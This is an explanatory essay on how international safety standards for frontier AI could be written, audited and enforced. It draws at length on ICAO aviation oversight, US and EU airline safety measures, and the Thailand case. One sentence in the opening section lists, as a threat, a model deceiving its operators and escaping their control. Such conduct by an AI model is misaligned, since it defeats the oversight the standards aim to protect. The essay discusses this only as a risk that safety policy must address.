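# International Safety Standards for Advanced AI: How to Write Them, Check Them and Get Them Followed, Compared with Aviation

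## What standards are and why anyone complies with them

International safety standards for advanced AI are published requirements that developers of the most capable AI systems would follow wherever they work, to prevent those systems from causing severe harm. A standard is a published set of requirements for a product, process or organisation, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards cover everyday things such as the size of printer paper and the thread of a screw. According to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons for AI from other industries, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, alone has over 24,000. Civil aviation is the obvious comparison for AI because airlines across the world work under safety standards from one United Nations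 agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

Advanced AI, which many authors call frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the models behind them. A model is the trained program that produces a system's answers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale. It lists the dangers that safety standards mostly address. A model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to cause a catastrophe, although defenders can use the same skill to repair them. It could let a person without training design and make a biological or chemical weapon. It could also deceive the people who run it and escape their control. The definition includes models that might have such abilities as well as models that do, because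 a developer has to take precautions before anyone knows which kind it has built.

### From a requirement to a certificate

That reasoning leads to a requirement that appears in some form in most proposals, that companies test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Nobody could check whether a company had met this requirement, because it doesn't specify which capabilities count, how hard the testers must try, or whether a trial with a thousand customers counts as release.

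A standard answers such questions in writing. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, say that standards break a general duty into tasks, documents and checks that an outsider can audit. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. So a standard might state that the developer shall run a named set of tests of whether the model helps with pathogens and cyberattacks, shall test the version it intends to sell, shall repeat each test and report how much the results vary, and should invite outside specialists to try to defeat the safeguards. A company could conform without inviting the specialists, but not without repeating the tests. Repetition is needed because a model can give different outputs to the same input. For this reason, Bisconti and Galisai want safety measurements to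 come with confidence intervals and a packaged test environment in which a third party can rerun everything.

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a standard's requirements are met, such as testing, inspection or audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, sorts these procedures by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the company checks itself. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital group deciding whether to buy it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the company and has no such interest. If a company hires an outside consultant but controls the work, the assessment is still first-party. By that rule, an assessment is also first-party when an AI developer pays outside experts to attack its model and decides what they may look at and publish.

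For the testing requirement, a third-party auditor would read the test records, rerun a sample and confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. If the evidence holds up, the result is certification, a formal statement by a third party or an authority that a product, company or country meets a standard. (When a company makes this statement about itself, it is called a declaration.) Certifiers repeat the checks at intervals to keep a certificate valid, and they can suspend or withdraw it. A certificate for this requirement covers less than a customer might assume. It shows that the company tested the model in the prescribed way, but not how well the model did, unless the standard also sets a result that the model must reach.

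A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier that issued it, so someone must check the certifiers too. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do its work. Narayanan and colleagues recommended that the US government commission a study on which bodies should accredit AI certifiers, so that different certifiers would judge the same evidence alike. An international accreditation system already exists for other products. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which covered certifiers, and a sister body that covered laboratories. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* calls it the single international authority on accreditation. The organisation also runs a recognition arrangement,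 which it said at its launch should help governments and customers trust and accept accredited results (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026).

A company can adopt a standard, pay a certifier and advertise the certificate for business reasons, without any law requiring it. Where a law does apply, it usually makes the duty compulsory and leaves the method to the standard. Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A buyer can have much the same effect by requiring the standard in a contract. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association that favours standards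 industry helps to write, recommends in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that governments refer to existing standards in both their laws and their purchasing.

### Product, process, performance and management

Standards differ in what they fix, and the differences decide how much a certificate is worth.

A product standard specifies the features a product must have. The British standard for household plugs sets the size and spacing of three rectangular pins. A process standard specifies how to do a piece of work, such as the testing requirement above. A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method open. For example, LEED, a building standard that Narayanan and colleagues studied, sets targets in areas such as water use and the lifetime carbon emissions of materials. An AI equivalent might cap how often a model gives usable help with a pathogen.

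A management-system standard applies to the organisation and covers who is responsible for what, which records the company keeps and how it handles problems. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) noted that most people associate certification with this kind of standard, through ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A company that adopts it has to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check that it does these things.

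Management-system standards are the easiest to apply to every company, but they address harm least directly. A developer could keep excellent records on a model that helps people make weapons. Performance standards address harm most directly, but they need a numerical limit and a test that gives similar results in different laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard can set the limit, since a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in moderating online posts would be unacceptable in diagnosing patients. This objection seems weaker for the gravest dangers, because a bank and a hospital have about the same tolerance for a model that explains how to make a pathogen. For these dangers, the harder problem is keeping test results consistent between laboratories while the models and the ways of attacking them keep changing.

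### When meeting the standard counts as meeting the law

Technology laws tend to set aims, such as adequate risk management, and a company may not know whether it has done enough to meet them. The European Union addresses this with a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities presume that a company following an approved standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act applies this rule to AI. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and independent consultants examine an annex that matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. The Commission then lists the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the legal effect comes from this listing, not from the standard itself.

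The first AI standard to go through the procedure shows the difference. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a management-system standard for providers of AI systems, on 12 July 2026. Their announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), said that it "changes everything", but the standard had no legal effect for three months. The Commission then listed it, and from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, companies could rely on the same text before a regulator.

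Bisconti and Galisai write that under the presumption the company still has to obey the law, but the burden of evidence shifts. An authority can still overturn the presumption if it finds a real fault. The Commission described it less accurately in a reply that the European Ombudsman published, writing that manufacturers who rely on listed standards automatically count as compliant. A listed standard still saves the company a good deal of work. Without one, each developer would have to invent its own proof that it had done enough, and each assessor would have to work through evidence in an unfamiliar form.

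Developers of advanced AI do not have this option yet. EN 18286 supports the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement, and does not cover testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption. If a developer of the most capable models follows neither the code nor a listed standard, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

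### Plugs and races

Legal convenience only partly explains why companies comply. Many standards spread without legal backing, and others fail even though everyone involved thinks they are sensible. Two small games show why. The numbers are invented units of profit, and the first number in each cell is for the company named on the left.

Suppose that company A makes sockets and company B makes the plugs for kettles and lamps. Each chooses round or flat pins.

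| | B chooses round | B chooses flat |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses round** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **A chooses flat** | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

If B chooses round pins, A earns 10 by matching and 2 by not matching. The same is true for flat pins, and for B. Once both have chosen the same shape, neither can gain by changing alone, so no inspector is needed. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The two may still disagree about which shape to choose. If A already owned machinery for round pins, it might earn 12 from a round standard and only 8 from a flat one, so it would argue for round pins in the committee. But if it lost, it would still comply, because 8 is better than 2. Standards for file formats, or for how one program sends requests to another, mostly work like this.

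Safety work is different when companies are racing each other. Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 20. Thorough testing costs each company 3 and delays its release. If both test, or neither does, they release together and take in 10 each. If only one skips testing, it releases first and takes in 14, while the other takes in 6. Skipping also makes an accident more likely. An accident at either company brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums for both, so each company that skips adds an expected 3 to both companies' costs.

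| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **A skips** | 11, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A earns 7 by testing and 11 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 0 by testing and 4 by skipping. Whatever B does, A earns 4 more by skipping. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 7 each by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on the standard does not solve it, because even if both companies sincerely vote for it, each still earns more by leaving the testing to the other.

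Anderljung and colleagues expected something like this in 2023. In their judgement, which they had not tested with measurements, voluntary certification might help get developers to comply, but probably not enough unless governments could punish breaches or require licences. Some of the contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This can make their judgement more credible, because people inside the companies know the commercial pressure well, or less credible, because large companies can benefit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

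The result depends most on the expected cost that each company adds by skipping. If that cost were 8 instead of 3, A would earn 6 by skipping while B tested and 7 by testing, so both companies would test even with nobody watching. Whether safety is a dilemma therefore depends partly on how much of the harm falls on the company that caused it. A company that sold a faulty kettle might bear most of the harm, but nearly all the harm from an epidemic would fall on people who had never dealt with the company responsible, and no court could recover more than that company owned.

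### The compliance condition

The same reasoning gives a test for any standard. A company that looks only to its own profit complies when the cost of complying is at most the probability of detection times the penalty, plus the commercial gain from being certified, plus the saving in liability and insurance. In symbols:

C ≤ p × F + G + L

C, the cost of complying, includes staff, computing, auditors' fees and the sales a company loses by releasing later. A presumption of conformity lowers C because the company no longer has to devise its own proof.

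The probability of detection, p, is the chance that someone discovers a breach and can prove it. F is the resulting penalty, whether a fine or the loss of permission to sell, expressed in money. Because the two are multiplied, a huge fine deters little if nobody expects to pay it. A penalty of 100 with a 1 in 50 chance of detection deters no more than a penalty of 2 that is certain to be imposed.

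G, the commercial gain, is the extra profit from customers who prefer certified companies or buy only from them. It gives companies a reason to comply only if those that don't comply can't get the certificate. If an auditor is easy to fool, or too eager for the fee, a careless company earns G as well, and G drops out of the comparison between complying and not complying. Accreditation therefore directly affects whether companies comply.

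L is the amount a careful company can expect to save in liability damages and insurance premiums.

In the race above, C is 7 (3 for the testing and 4 in lost sales) and L is 3, so penalties and certification together must add up to at least 4. Plug makers need no penalty because they gain enough from matching.

The condition deliberately leaves out several things. Some companies do safety work because their founders or staff believe in it, and they will comply at a loss, at least while they can afford to. The condition counts reputation only where it brings in customers, which is part of G. A good name also helps a company recruit researchers and get a hearing from governments, but nobody can price those benefits with much confidence. The condition also assumes that a company knows whether it is complying. A developer may run every test in good faith and miss a dangerous ability, or release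 an update that it wrongly thought too small to need retesting. A larger penalty may make such a company more careful, but it cannot deter a breach that the company does not know it is committing.

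## How aviation gets countries and airlines to comply

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 states signed in Chicago in December 1944, gives each state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, and scheduled international flights may enter only with that state's permission. States' power to enforce aviation safety standards comes mostly from this requirement. If a government doubts that a foreign airline is safe, it can refuse entry. The penalty in the compliance condition, F, is then the airline's loss of that market, and no international court has to impose it.

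The Chicago Convention also set up ICAO, which now has 193 member states. ICAO writes standards and checks whether governments apply them, but national authorities certify aircraft and fine airlines. According to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), ICAO "has no power to police the skies" and cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an airline for poor safety. ICAO itself says that interpreting and implementing its standards is a sovereign responsibility of states.

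### How a standard becomes a national rule

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, in 19 annexes to the Convention and six sets of procedures for air navigation. They cover subjects from pilots' licences to the transport of dangerous goods. An ICAO standard has more legal force than an ISO standard, because states have agreed by treaty either to follow it or to declare that they don't. States should try to follow recommended practices.

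Proposals for ICAO standards come from states, industry bodies and ICAO's technical panels. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts nominated by states, revises the text after states and industry have commented. Its final recommendation includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The Council of 36 elected states then votes, and adoption requires two thirds of its members, or 24 votes. The adopted text goes to all 193 member states and takes effect unless a majority of them, at least 97, object before the deadline, so a government that does nothing has accepted the standard. The Council normally adopts amendments in March for use from November, and a majority of states has never blocked one, according to Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*. The process typically takes about two years from first proposal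 to adoption.

Changing the Convention itself takes far longer. In 2016 ICAO's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, agreed to enlarge the Council from 36 states to 40. The change needed the approval of 128 states, and Flight Safety Foundation (2026) reported in June 2026 that ICAO had received it. If every technical standard needed the same approval, the rules would lag years behind the aircraft. But adoption by silence means that a government can let a standard take effect without having the laws or inspectors to apply it.

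### The price of an exception

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it, but Article 38 of the Convention requires the state to notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard at once, or within 60 days after an amendment. The Council then tells every other member.

Such an exception can release other countries from their duty under Article 33 to recognise a country's airworthiness certificates and crew licences. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, France has to accept the certificate and licences that Kenya has issued or validated, provided that Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This mutual recognition spares airlines a separate approval in every country they serve. The Convention also requires any aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified to carry a full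 list of the shortfalls and get permission from each country it enters.

So a government can opt out of nearly any standard at home, though not over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply directly. But if its own rules are too weak, it can't make other countries accept them. A country with a large domestic market and few international flights might find this bearable, but a small country whose airline depends on foreign routes has much less choice.

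Article 38 relies on governments to report their own shortfalls, and for about fifty years nobody checked systematically whether they did.

### Auditing governments

In 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and the 1990s, ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) to verify whether countries keep their commitments. Its auditors examine the government authority responsible for aviation, not airlines or airports.

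ICAO's auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. The first five cover what a state has to set up, and the last three cover how it uses what it has set up. The averages below, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, show the percentage of requirements that states met.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
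| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. An authority with clear functions and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information for that staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance of licence and certificate holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues, including enforcement | 55.1 | 57.1 |

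The scores come from a questionnaire. The edition auditors used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 "protocol questions", each tied to one element. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. If they can't get enough evidence that the state complies, they mark it not satisfactory. The overall score, called effective implementation, is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. Suppose 90 questions about designing and building aircraft do not apply to a country that makes none. If it satisfies 490 of the other 700, its score is 70%.

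Each question counts the same, so a gap in a training manual can lower a country's overall score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO partly corrects for this with two more scores, one for the last three elements alone and one for priority questions that strongly affect flight safety. Comparisons between countries are more informative when they include these scores as well as the overall one.

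The world average score rose from 62.47% to 68.67% in the ten years to the end of 2024, and Omobola put it at 70.4% in April 2026. Scores vary widely between states. According to an ICAO (2025) poster, 86 states scored 75% or higher. In April 2026 South Africa received a preliminary score of 95.12%, which the law firm Deneys reported as the eighth highest in the world. On the eighth element, resolving safety issues, the average was 70.5% in ICAO's Europe and North Atlantic region and 35.7% in its Western and Central African region. Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen had never been audited, although the 187 states that had been audited account for 99% of international traffic.

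ICAO doesn't penalise a state for a low score, or even for an auditor's most serious finding. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets someone use a licence or certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, for example by certifying airlines without examining them, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives the technical details to all members so that they can take whatever action they think necessary, and the state concerned must report regularly on how it is fixing the problem. If the state doesn't fix it, ICAO also names the state on a public website. ICAO can also raise a concern against a state that fails to answer a mandatory request for information.

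ICAO also gives states with significant safety concerns priority for technical help. Zimbabwe resolved one about its air navigation services in August 2026, as ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported.

### Other governments impose the penalties

The Convention contains penalties, but disputes seldom reach the stage where they apply. Under Article 84, the Council can decide a dispute between states, and the losing side can appeal. If the Council finds that an airline is ignoring the final decision, Article 87 obliges every member to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 says that the Assembly "shall" suspend a defaulting state's votes in the Assembly and the Council, although ICAO's answers to common questions say "may". The Council first decided the merits of a dispute in May 2025,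 when it found that Russia had breached the Convention over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014.

Individual governments can act much sooner. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people, and in 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme. Like ICAO, the FAA assesses a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. It checks the authority against ICAO's standards for licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, then puts the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply for US routes in the normal way. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but can't add any. US airlines also have to stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

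India's case suggests that the threat of a downgrade alone can move a government. An FAA assessment found problems in September 2013, and the Indian cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors on 20 January 2014. The FAA downgraded India anyway eleven days later and restored Category 1 in April 2015. Mexico spent longer in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. As travel recovered from the pandemic during those months, US airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not. A downgrade punishes airlines for their regulator's failures, which is hard on a careful airline but gives a country's richest aviation companies a reason to demand a better regulator.

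The European Union goes further and publishes a list of airlines that are banned from flying there or may do so only under restrictions. The European Commission issued the first EU list in March 2006 under a 2005 regulation, after several European countries had kept their own lists. Aviation experts from the member states advise the Commission on each update. The Commission can ban a single airline on evidence of serious deficiencies, or every airline from a country whose aviation authority it does not trust. In June 2025 the list banned 169 airlines. Of these, 142 came from 17 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 were Russian, and five were banned individually for serious deficiencies. Passengers can also check the list before booking flights outside Europe, such as a domestic flight in Nepal.

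Both systems use evidence about authorities and airlines, much of it on paper. In ramp inspections, officials also examine the aircraft itself. Article 16 of the Convention lets a country's officials search foreign aircraft on landing or departure and examine their documents. In the European programme, inspectors check crew licences, emergency equipment, visible damage and other items between flights. They grade each finding as minor, significant or major. After a major finding, they can make the crew fix the fault before leaving, or ground the aircraft. A short inspection reveals little about how an airline trains its pilots, but the participating countries pool their results, and the Commission may review an airline with repeated bad findings. ICAO (2022) reminded its members that surveillance of foreign airlines is an obligation as well as a right, and that they must take action where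 safety requires it.

Companies also put pressure on each other. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade association for airlines, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Airlines must pass it to become or remain IATA members, and many use it to choose the partners whose flights they will sell. IOSA examines airlines directly, which ICAO's audits of governments do not. The two programmes have recently moved closer together. Serkan Simitcioglu, who ran IOSA from 2014 to early 2026, now oversees ICAO's audits, according to Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *USOAP Insight*, the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme.

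Leasing companies own about half of the world's airliners. Their contracts usually require maintenance to the standards of a leading regulator, so that the lessor can later lease the aircraft to another airline. Insurers commonly refuse to insure an aircraft without a valid airworthiness certificate, and an airline that flies without insurance breaks its lease. So an airline can lose its aircraft as well as its routes if other countries no longer trust its certificate. In the compliance condition, this pressure adds to both G and L.

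### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand faced most of these pressures in turn. ICAO auditors visited in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its Department of Civil Aviation certified airlines, which ICAO treated as a significant safety concern. In March, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO issued its public warning on 18 June, when it put a red flag beside Thailand on its website.

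Existing flights continued, so the established airlines mostly lost the chance to grow. The damage was worse for newcomers whose plans depended on the closed routes. NokScoot, a low-cost airline with large aircraft for longer flights, had meant to start flying to Japan in 2015, but its first scheduled flight to Tokyo did not leave until June 2018.

The Thai government replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, in October 2015. On 1 December the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2. The downgrade did little immediate harm, because Thai Airways had closed its last US route, to Los Angeles, a few weeks earlier and no other Thai airline flew there. Later that month the European Commission updated its list and did not ban any Thai airlines.

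The new authority then had to recertify the airlines from the beginning, and it hired the British regulator's consulting arm to help. In September 2017 it barred 12 airlines from flying abroad because they had not finished the process. ICAO's inspectors returned the same month, and in October ICAO removed the flag, 33 months after the audit. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

The first penalties came from countries that Thai airlines badly wanted to serve, before either ICAO's public flag or the US downgrade. Penalties also depended on each government's judgement. On much the same facts, Japan froze new flights, the United States downgraded Thailand's rating and the European Union took no action against Thai airlines. It is less clear why Thailand took under three years to satisfy ICAO but more than nine to satisfy the FAA. The FAA makes its own assessment and may have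 found more to correct. But with no Thai flights to the United States, hardly anyone in Thailand was losing money from the US rating, which can't have made improving it urgent.

### Whether audits made flying safer

India and Thailand both changed their institutions under pressure, but people tend to remember cases like these, so they may not be typical. ICAO has tried two ways of measuring its programme's effect across all countries.

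ICAO has compared the number of fatal accidents with the number that might have happened without its audits. It took the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999, applied it to each year's traffic up to 2024, and plotted the result against the actual number of accidents. Actual accidents fell while the projection rose with traffic. Using the lowest rate makes the projection cautious, but the comparison has no control group. The audits began everywhere at about the same time, and airlines were meanwhile buying better aircraft and installing better warning equipment. ICAO acknowledges other causes, including improvements in technology, and credits the audits only as one part of a combined effort. The graph is about equally consistent with the audits having a large or a small effect.

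The other compares each country's latest audit with its previous one. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The average change across all 89 was a gain of 4.94 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme improves oversight. It may well be right, but 39 falls in 89 comparisons is a lot for a programme that works steadily. Some of the movement in both directions could also be chance, since a country with an unusually bad audit will tend to do better next time even if nothing changes, and one with an unusually good audit will tend to do worse. ICAO also revises its questions from time to time, which can change a country's score even if its oversight stays the same.

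Large jumps in a score between audits need even more careful interpretation. Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in 2026 after what ICAO calls a coordinated validation mission. On such a visit, inspectors check whether a state has corrected the faults from its last audit. They don't re-examine everything the state passed, so the score will usually go up. Nigeria's corrections may be real, but a full audit would be a stronger test.

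The table of critical elements is more informative about behaviour. From 2014 to 2024, scores for the five elements that a state sets up rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for licensing and surveillance each rose by about half as much, and the score for resolving safety issues rose by 2 points. Governments have passed laws and trained staff faster than they have learned to act against airlines that break the rules. Enforcement is harder to show an auditor than a law is, because it takes years of inspections and sometimes a dispute with the national airline.

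According to IATA, airlines on the IOSA register had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. The audit should not be credited with the whole gap, because airlines that join tend to be richer, with newer fleets and better airports, and might have had fewer accidents without it. The register still helps lessors and partner airlines find safer airlines, whatever the cause. But a government deciding whether to make such an audit compulsory would need to know how much of the difference the audit produces.

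### Uneven enforcement and unreported differences

ICAO has found that many governments can't do the safety work the regime relies on. About 45% have not finished setting up a full surveillance programme for their airlines. Around 40% lack procedures for moving from a warning to a fine or suspension when an airline doesn't correct a fault. Pilots' and industry groups, in a statement that IFALPA published, also complain that some states never finish or publish their accident investigation reports.

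ICAO's main explanation is a shortage of qualified staff. It found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation and accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough of them, and airlines often pay better. If that is the cause, penalties alone will not help much, because they do not increase the supply of qualified inspectors. Neighbouring countries can share inspectors through a regional safety organisation, and Peytchev and colleagues describe how ICAO now assesses such organisations on request. ICAO completed the first assessment under the revised scheme in October 2024, for the East African Community's agency. The national government remains responsible even when a regional body does the work.

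Unreported differences undermine the Convention more, because under Article 33 countries accept each other's certificates on the assumption that the rules behind them meet the minimum. Over 60% of the states audited have an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from ICAO standards, as Article 38 requires, but more than a third do not. And 80% of states have trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that pilots and airlines consult, so for many countries nobody can easily check whether the rules meet the minimum.

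A missing notice does not necessarily mean a dangerous practice. The unreported rule may be stricter than ICAO's, since states must report those too, and some states lack the experts to compare thousands of provisions with their own law. Audits catch some of what governments fail to report, but ICAO's only penalty for not reporting is another unsatisfactory answer in the audit. Reporting a weak rule gives other countries grounds to reject a certificate, so a government that reports a shortfall can end up worse off than one that does not.

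### Politics and blacklists

The countries that impose the penalties are mostly rich, and critics see a double standard. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, but a small state cannot retaliate against the FAA. Twelve of the 17 countries under general EU bans in June 2025 were African. A ban on a whole country also penalizes its safe airlines. The European Commission banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, cleared a few, including the national airline Garuda, in 2009, and did not clear the rest until 2018.

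Defenders of the list can point out that airlines have a right to be heard before a ban, that the criteria are public and that countries do come off the list. The African bans also broadly match ICAO's separate findings, in which its two regions south of the Sahara have the lowest scores for surveillance and for resolving safety issues. The FAA has downgraded India, Mexico and Thailand, which it probably wouldn't have done if its decisions were purely political, since the United States had reasons to keep their goodwill. Politics could still play a part in close cases, where an assessor has room for judgement.

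Russia is the hardest case. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft from Russian airlines. Russia kept hundreds of them and entered them in its own register, although under the Convention an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates because it could no longer oversee their safety. In April the Commission put 21 Russian airlines on its list. It insisted that this was purely a safety decision, not a further sanction, and it did have a proper safety argument. But the safety problem arose from the sanctions, so the two motives are hard to separate.

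ICAO declared a significant safety concern over Russia in June 2022, but this did not ground the aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation (2023) found that they were still flying in international airspace and to airports outside Russia and Belarus, and argued that the countries admitting them had a duty to check that they met ICAO standards. The regime cannot force those countries to check. An airline barred from Europe can keep flying to countries that value the air link more than the rule, so the threat of losing market access is weaker when enough countries will still admit its aircraft.

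### ICAO's work on compliance in 2026

ICAO is now trying to fix some of these weaknesses, including the age of its evidence. By the end of 2024, it had used its current audit method, which was about a decade old, in only 159 of the 187 states it had ever audited. In 2025 it conducted 20 activities and postponed seven. At that rate it would need more than nine years to visit every member once, and many of these visits are not full audits. Inspectors recorded 2,862 new findings during the year and closed 985. In their July 2026 issue, Peytchev and colleagues interviewed Simitcioglu, who sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has made no formal decision. A limit would stop governments from relying on good scores from long ago, but it would also leave gaps in the evidence unless ICAO finds more auditors.

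A new study group with experts from 13 countries and several European and Caribbean bodies will meet from September 2026 to May 2027. It will consider how the audits could rely more on data and results, and whether to revise the deadlines for correcting faults. Since August 2026, auditors have also asked new questions about how well governments oversee the safety management systems of airlines and other companies. More than 110 auditors prepared by taking a course that covered, among other things, how to tell a process that exists only on paper from one that people use.

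Article 12 of the Convention requires every state to enforce the rules of the air, including against its own aircraft abroad. If a pilot breaks them over a foreign country, that country often has to ask the pilot's home authority to act. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* reports that in October 2026 ICAO called enforcement "inconsistent" and said coordination was often lacking. ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance on the article and an online platform where countries can report suspected violations to the responsible official in another country. It also accepted that states could meet their duty with fines, civil cases or retraining as well as criminal prosecution.

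The platform might help when complaints go unanswered because nobody knows whom to contact, but it would do nothing about a government that ignores the complaints it receives. The committee stressed that both tools are non-binding, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026), and the Council has yet to consider them.

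## Deciding which parts of the aviation model suit advanced AI

Despite its gaps, the aviation regime appeals to people who want international rules for AI. On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote that AI would in time need a similar set-up, as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Thousands of standards and regulations govern how companies build and service aircraft and how airports operate. Teo argued that without them, passengers and crews would not trust aircraft enough to board, and civil aviation would never have grown.

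Some researchers propose jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify a country's system of regulation instead of individual companies or products, and cite ICAO's structure as a precedent. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) calls aviation "an optimal platform to counter AI vulnerabilities" because of its tight rules and certification. The paper is about AI used within aviation, where most systems have a defined job, so its point applies only partly to a general-purpose model.

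Teo's argument works best if the people who use AI are also the people it might hurt, as airline passengers are. The case for copying ICAO depends on whether an inspector can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators decide how reliable an aircraft's systems must be by asking what would happen if they failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, contains these limits:

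| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

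The last figure, one in a billion, comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that problems with aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It therefore wanted fewer than one severe accident caused by these systems in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

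So the target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and it depends on a round-number guess about how many kinds there are. The FAA doesn't use the target as a goal for the accident rate. It also doesn't accept a tiny calculated probability as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by flying. If failures happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a rate of r would produce one only 5% of the time:

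e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

With r at one in a billion per hour, T is about three billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 340 years. The same formula shows that a short test proves little. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per hour.

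### How engineers avoid three billion hours of testing

Aircraft makers assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and have to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They usually rely on redundancy, meaning more than one independent way of doing the same job.

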